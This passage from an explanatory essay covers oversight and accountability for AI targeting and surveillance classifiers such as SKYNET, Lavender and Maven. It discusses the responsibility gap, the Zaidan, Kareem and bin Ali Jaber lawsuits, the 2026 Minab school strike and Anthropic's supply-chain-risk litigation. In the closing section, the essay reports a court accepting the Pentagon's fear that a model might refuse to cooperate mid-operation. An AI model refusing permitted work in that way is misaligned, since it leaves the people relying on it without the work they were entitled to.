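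Deeks suggested in an earlier article that Congress regulate high-risk national security AI much as it regulates covert action, which requires the president's approval and notice to the intelligence committees. This would ensure that somebody outside the agency knew a system existed, whereas Ashcroft did not know about STELLARWIND's bulk collection. However, the committees would not learn from notice alone whether the system worked.

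### Which figures an overseer would need

Congress can ask for error rates without passing a law. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2 November 2026) proposes questions that lawmakers should ask Pentagon officials about the use of AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Officials can answer a general question about safeguards with an assurance that humans make the final decision, but this is harder to do when lawmakers ask for counts.

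Suppose an agency sent a committee this invented record for one year:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Searched | 55 million |
| Flagged | 4,450 |
| Dropped after review | 4,000 |
| Placed under surveillance | 450 |
| Later confirmed as couriers | 40 |
| Later cleared | 160 |
| Still unresolved | 250 |

The agency could calculate the precision of its surveillance list in three ways. It is 9% if only confirmed couriers count as correct, 20% if unresolved cases are left out, and 64% if everyone the agency has not cleared counts as correct, which is the rule used in the drone reports. A committee that received only the percentage could not tell which method the agency had used, so it needs the counts, with unresolved cases listed separately.

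It could then ask an inspector general to investigate a random 50 of the 250. If five turned out to be couriers, the true precision would be around 14%.

Misses are harder to count, because there is no list of missed couriers. Randomly checking unflagged phones would be useless when only about one in a million belongs to a courier. But agencies also find couriers through informants and captured documents. If they had found 20 that way and the model had flagged only eight of them, its miss rate would be around 60%. The committee would also need to know the threshold and the date of any change to it, the size of the original test and who ran it, and separate error rates for groups such as journalists.

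No 2026 law appears to require an agency to give Congress a model's false-positive rate, miss rate or precision. Of the bills described earlier, Senator Slotkin's comes closest to doing so, because under it a system's error rate would be compared with that of trained people. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the House committee's proposal to widen the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons would be a "big change". A wider directive would not by itself send any figures to Congress, though. The 2024 framework is apparently gone, so the Act of 2007 is the remaining possible route for these figures to reach Congress.

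## Who answers for a wrong identification

When an agency mistakes a farmer for a courier and kills him, his family may want to know who caused the error, who is to blame for it, who owes them an explanation, and who owes them a remedy, such as money or a corrected record. The answer can be a different person for each question, and for some it may be nobody.

The Kabul strike of August 2021 shows that causing a wrong identification, explaining it, taking responsibility for it and being punished for it are separate matters. The drone crew and their commanders caused ten deaths by misreading Zemari Ahmadi's working day. An Air Force inspector general attributed the error partly to confirmation bias and poor communication. General Kenneth McKenzie, the regional commander, said he was "fully responsible". But the inspector general found no violation of law, and the Pentagon punished nobody. It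 promised the family condolence payments and help with leaving Afghanistan.

No classifier is known to have played a part in Kabul. Some philosophers think it is much harder to blame anyone for a wrong identification when a classifier contributed to it.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term in a 2004 paper, *The Responsibility Gap*, and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

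1. A person is to blame for a result only if he could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. A learning machine works out its own rules from data, so its makers and users can neither foresee nor control what it does in a particular case.
3. Therefore, no person is to blame for what it does in that case.
4. The machine is not to blame either, because it cannot understand a reproach or suffer a punishment.
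5. Therefore, nobody is to blame.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or live with the gap. Sparrow went further, arguing that it would be wrong to use weapons that choose their own targets, because a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it. Blaming the programmer could be unfair, since the programmer may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose badly, and so could blaming the commander, who sent the weapon out but did not pick the target. Sparrow compared these weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions in battle but cannot fairly bear full responsibility for them.

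Both philosophers were writing about machines more independent than a program that ranks phones. SKYNET's random forest did not attack anyone or change its rules after training. The second premise still partly applies, though. Nobody at the NSA decided that a journalist's phone should get a very high score, and with 80 features, such a score would have been hard to predict.

### What people could foresee and control

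The usual reply is that the second premise holds for individual cases but not for error rates. The NSA team could not have known which innocent people its random forest would flag, but its own test implied there would be thousands. An Israeli commander who knew of Lavender's reported 10% error rate and let his staff approve 37,000 names unchecked could foresee about 3,700 mistakes. On this view, not knowing who will be harmed is no more an excuse in these cases than it is for a driver who speeds through a village.

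People also make most of the decisions that determine the error rate. They choose the training examples, set the threshold, decide how much testing is enough and approve the model for a particular use. Suppose 90% of the first 1,000 people a classifier identifies are militants. A commander who wants more targets has the threshold lowered, which adds another 500 people, only 60% of whom are militants. The 200 civilians among them are on the list because of his decision, even though he could not have named any of them.

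Sparrow partly accepted this. He agreed that an officer might take responsibility for a weapon's known risk of going astray, as with artillery, but thought this became unfair as machines made more of the choices. That worry is reasonable for a weapon that finds and attacks people on its own, but much less persuasive for a list that people have to approve.

Many people may each contribute a little to a wrong identification, so that no individual's share seems large enough to blame him for a death. Even if an agency tests a model thoroughly and investigates each flag, it may still identify the wrong man, and then perhaps nobody is at fault. The same is true when a usually reliable informant is wrong, so machine learning did not create this problem. The man's family may still be owed an explanation and a remedy.

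Under international law, a state can be held responsible even if no individual is guilty. It is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces and intelligence agencies whatever tools they use, and a 1907 Hague convention obliges it to pay compensation when its forces violate the laws of land war. But the duty to compensate depends on a violation, and killing a civilian because of a reasonable mistake may not be one. Foreign victims also rarely have a court where they can bring a claim. The United States makes condolence payments, but it treats them as voluntary and not as an admission of fault.

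### Blame on the last person in the chain

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, was more concerned that blame would fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and the organisation behind it. One of her cases was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with confusing readings. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' errors.

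An officer who approves a machine's suggestions could easily absorb blame in this way, particularly if he lacks the time, evidence or authority to reject them. His signature is on the order, but the names of the people who chose the threshold or skipped a test may not appear in the file. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". The official was right that software can't be responsible, but the chain of command may not include the people who built the model, reported its error rate or decided to buy it.

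Elish's argument does not excuse every operator. An officer is to blame for what he missed if he had an hour, a full file and the authority to refuse, but signed without reading the file.

### Honest mistakes and commanders' duties

Criminal law makes it harder still to hold anyone to account. Someone who kills a farmer because he honestly believes the man is an al-Qaeda fighter has made a mistake of fact, so he lacks the intention required for the crime of deliberately attacking civilians. Under US military law, an honest mistake of fact is a defence to some charges, but for others the mistake must also be reasonable. A mistake about the law is generally no defence, so an officer who bombs a man he knows to be a farmer usually can't excuse it by saying he thought the man was a lawful target because his cousin was a fighter.

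When a classifier makes the identification, blame for an error depends largely on whether it was reasonable to believe the output. Gary Corn, formerly a senior lawyer for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the top US military officer, told Lyngaas that an investigator would ask this about the intelligence and any AI system behind it. Suppose an officer receives a phone number from SKYNET's better forest with the note "false alarm rate 0.008%". He may honestly conclude that the phone's user is almost certainly a courier, when the chance is about 1.1%. If his briefers knew the 1.1% figure and left it out, they deserve more of the blame than he does. But leaving a figure out of a briefing is not a war crime, so everyone involved could easily escape charges.

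Under command responsibility, a superior is criminally liable for crimes by people under his control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and a computer cannot commit one. If the officer who approved the strike made an honest and reasonable mistake, he committed no crime, so his commander is not liable under this rule.

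A commander may still be liable for his own orders. If he orders attacks on everyone on a list, knowing that one name in ten is wrong and that nobody is checking, he can hardly plead a mistake of fact. Lawyers disagree about whether such recklessness is enough for a war crime.

Lyngaas finds that US law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on AI. If a rule prohibited attacking anyone based on a flag alone, an investigator would only have to show that a commander had broken it. Without such a rule, the investigator has to show that relying on the flag was unreasonable in the circumstances, which is much easier to dispute.

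### Zaidan and Kareem in court

Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera journalist named in the SKYNET slides, sued President Trump, the CIA and other parts of the US government in March 2017. His co-plaintiff was Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who reported from rebel-held parts of Syria. Both believed they were on a list of people the government had approved for killing, which they called the Kill List. They complained that they had received no notice and no chance to contest their inclusion.

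According to *Zaidan v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia), Zaidan alleged that his journalism had caused SKYNET to identify him as a potential terrorist, and he inferred from this that he was on the Kill List. In his complaint, he described SKYNET's metadata as including people's writings and social media posts, which go beyond the phone records in the slides.

Kareem's claim depended on five narrow escapes between June and August 2016. Strikes hit his office in Idlib twice. On another occasion, a Hellfire missile, a US-made weapon often fired from drones, destroyed his team's vehicle, and the blast flipped over the nearby vehicle he was sitting in.

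To sue in a US federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that can be traced to the defendant and that a ruling could remedy. In June 2018, Judge Rosemary Collyer dismissed Zaidan's claims for lack of standing. She found the link between SKYNET and the Kill List too speculative, according to Midpage's case summary, *Zaidan v. Trump* (2018). Her conclusion was fair because neither of the leaked briefings connects a score to a strike. Zaidan did not appeal.

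Collyer let part of Kareem's case continue. She held that courts could not decide whether the government had exceeded its powers or acted arbitrarily in listing him, because those were political questions, which the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president. But she was willing to hear his constitutional claims, including that he had a right to notice and a chance to respond before the government decided to kill him.

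Kareem then asked for evidence showing whether the United States had targeted him, on what basis and through what process, and whether it had carried out those five strikes. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which allows it to withhold evidence if disclosure would endanger national security, and gave the judge classified declarations that Kareem could not see. The judge, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, dismissed the case in September 2019. She opened her opinion, *Kareem v. Haspel*, by asking what could be more essential than "the right to due process before the government may take a life", but then wrote that federal courts had limited authority to resolve such questions.

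In January 2021, an appeals court ruled against Kareem for a different reason. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in *Kareem v. Haspel* (2021) that he had not plausibly alleged that the strikes were American or that anyone had aimed them at him. Idlib and Aleppo were major battlefields that summer, and Russia, Iran, Turkey and the United States were giving direct military help to different sides. The court therefore ordered his case dismissed for lack of standing and did not decide whether the state secrets privilege applied. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in November 2021, as Reprieve's *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem’s ‘kill list’ lawsuit* (2021) reports.

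The appeals court's reasoning was reasonable, since someone working in those cities in 2016 could have five narrow escapes without anyone aiming at him. But the ruling leaves a person in Kareem's position with almost no way to sue. He needs facts that suggest the United States targeted him before he can demand its records, and most of those facts would be in the records. Henderson accepted that a plaintiff may sue based on a belief when the defendant holds the necessary information, but the plaintiff must still state facts that support the belief.

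### The bin Ali Jaber case

The injury to Faisal bin Ali Jaber's family was much clearer, because a drone strike in Yemen killed two of his relatives in August 2012. He travelled to Washington with his lawyer, Cori Crider, who wrote in The Jordan Times that White House officials met him but nobody would explain why the strike had happened. The family said a Yemeni security official later gave one of them a bag containing $100,000 in US banknotes. If the money came from the United States, as they believed, they had received a kind of remedy but no explanation.

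In *bin Ali Jaber v. United States*, relatives of the dead men asked the courts to declare the strike unlawful. An appeals court rejected the case in June 2017, holding that the executive's decision to carry out a particular strike was a political question that judges could not second-guess.

Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote both the court's opinion and a separate concurrence making clear that she disliked the result. She accepted that precedent left her no choice, but asked who would check the executive if judges would not. She described congressional oversight as "a joke—and a bad one at that", and called on the president and Congress to set a clear policy for drone strikes and a way to hold people accountable for them.

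Neither lawsuit established what an algorithm had done. Crider's claim that software recommended the attack in Yemen remains an inference, and the court never considered evidence on it. No court found that SKYNET had led to Zaidan being put on a kill list, or even that the United States had targeted Kareem. All the claims failed before any plaintiff saw the government's evidence.

### A school in Minab

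The fullest public account of how a US targeting error happened concerns a building rather than a suspected militant. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

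Other counts differ. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, cites the local prosecutor's count of 156 deaths: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, two other adults and a teacher's unborn child. According to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, Iranian officials claimed in March that between 168 and 180 people had died, but nobody had independently confirmed those figures.

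Within three weeks, AI no longer seemed responsible for the strike on a school in Iran. Many people had first suspected it because they knew the military had been using Claude. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The ARY article also said the Pentagon had accepted responsibility, which the Pentagon had not publicly done. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed the analysts who build target lists. He thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

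Later reports explained why the data was still wrong. The school was on land that had belonged to a military compound, but satellite images showed walls and separate entrances dividing the two by 2017. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the note was in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The database's automated replacement is years behind schedule.

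In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation gave the Los Angeles Times an account that again included AI. They described a series of smaller failures, for which different people were responsible.

| Failure, according to the officials or earlier reports | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The database still listed the site as military | The intelligence staff who maintained it |
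| The 2019 note did not reach the database | The managers of the two systems |
| An order for an overwhelming first day left little time to finalise targets | The administration and senior commanders |
| Nobody from the civilian-harm team, which had gone from ten people to one, reviewed the site | Defense Secretary Hegseth, who made the cuts, and Central Command, which left the team out of the planning |
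| Some staff relied on the Maven software to flag outdated information | Those staff, their trainers and perhaps the supplier |

The September account is compatible with the earlier ones. The database already listed the school as a base when staff entered the site into Maven, and it became a recommended target for the first day. Nobody corrected the error, partly because people trusted Maven to catch stale data. AI therefore played a part in the strike but did not cause it.

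With this many failures, it is hard to say how much blame each person deserves. Suppose three independent checks would have caught the error 80%, 70% and 50% of the time. All three would miss it only 3% of the time. Whoever drops the weakest check raises that to 6%, and can truthfully say that the other two would probably have caught the mistake. But if three people reason this way and each drops a different check, nothing will catch it. Each is to blame for relying on the other checks without making sure that anyone was doing them.

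The United States had apparently not published its findings by the second half of November. Officials told the newspaper that the investigation had been all but complete for several months. In October, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold the report until at least after the elections of 3 November, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was still under way. A defence bill in the House would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completion. That report might provide the explanation that the courts did not provide in the earlier cases.

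The latest official finding is from the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran. In September, the mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. It said that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". If the mission is right, an honest belief that the school was a base would not be a complete defence. The finding is not binding. A White House spokeswoman replied that Iran was the only party in the conflict to have committed war crimes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

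In November, Iran threatened to find and punish two US Navy officers whom it blames for the strike, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran. The officers probably served on the ship that launched the missiles. If so, they would be a clear example of Elish's point, because a ship's crew receives coordinates and would have had little chance of discovering that a database on land was out of date.

### What suppliers may owe

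Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was to blame. People familiar with its contracts said the government is mainly responsible for the data, but that users often come to expect things of such software that the contract does not promise. Palantir has staff inside Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running. If they knew that officers were relying on a check that did not exist, they should have said so, whatever the contract required. Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

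American law protects military suppliers fairly well. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. The warning requirement is a sensible minimum for classifiers too. A company that knows its model flags journalists at a high rate and doesn't tell the government shares the blame for the resulting harm.

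A supplier can also try to control how its customers use a product. Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. In March 2026, the government declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to keep Claude out of defence contracts. Neither of Anthropic's restrictions would have covered Minab, where people approved the target.

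In August, a federal court in California found one of the designations unlawful and an unconstitutional attempt to punish Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the law applied only to suppliers with malicious intent.

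These rulings concerned procurement and free speech, and did not settle who answers for a strike. But the dispute affects how responsibility is shared. A company that can forbid a use has some control over it, and can fairly be asked why it allowed the uses it did. If the government insists on deciding every lawful use itself, it takes on more of the responsibility for them, though the company still has to be honest about what its model gets wrong.

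On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that the department was not using Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*). The California court's order against the first designation remains in force (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*), but the second designation lets the Pentagon keep excluding the company from its contracts.
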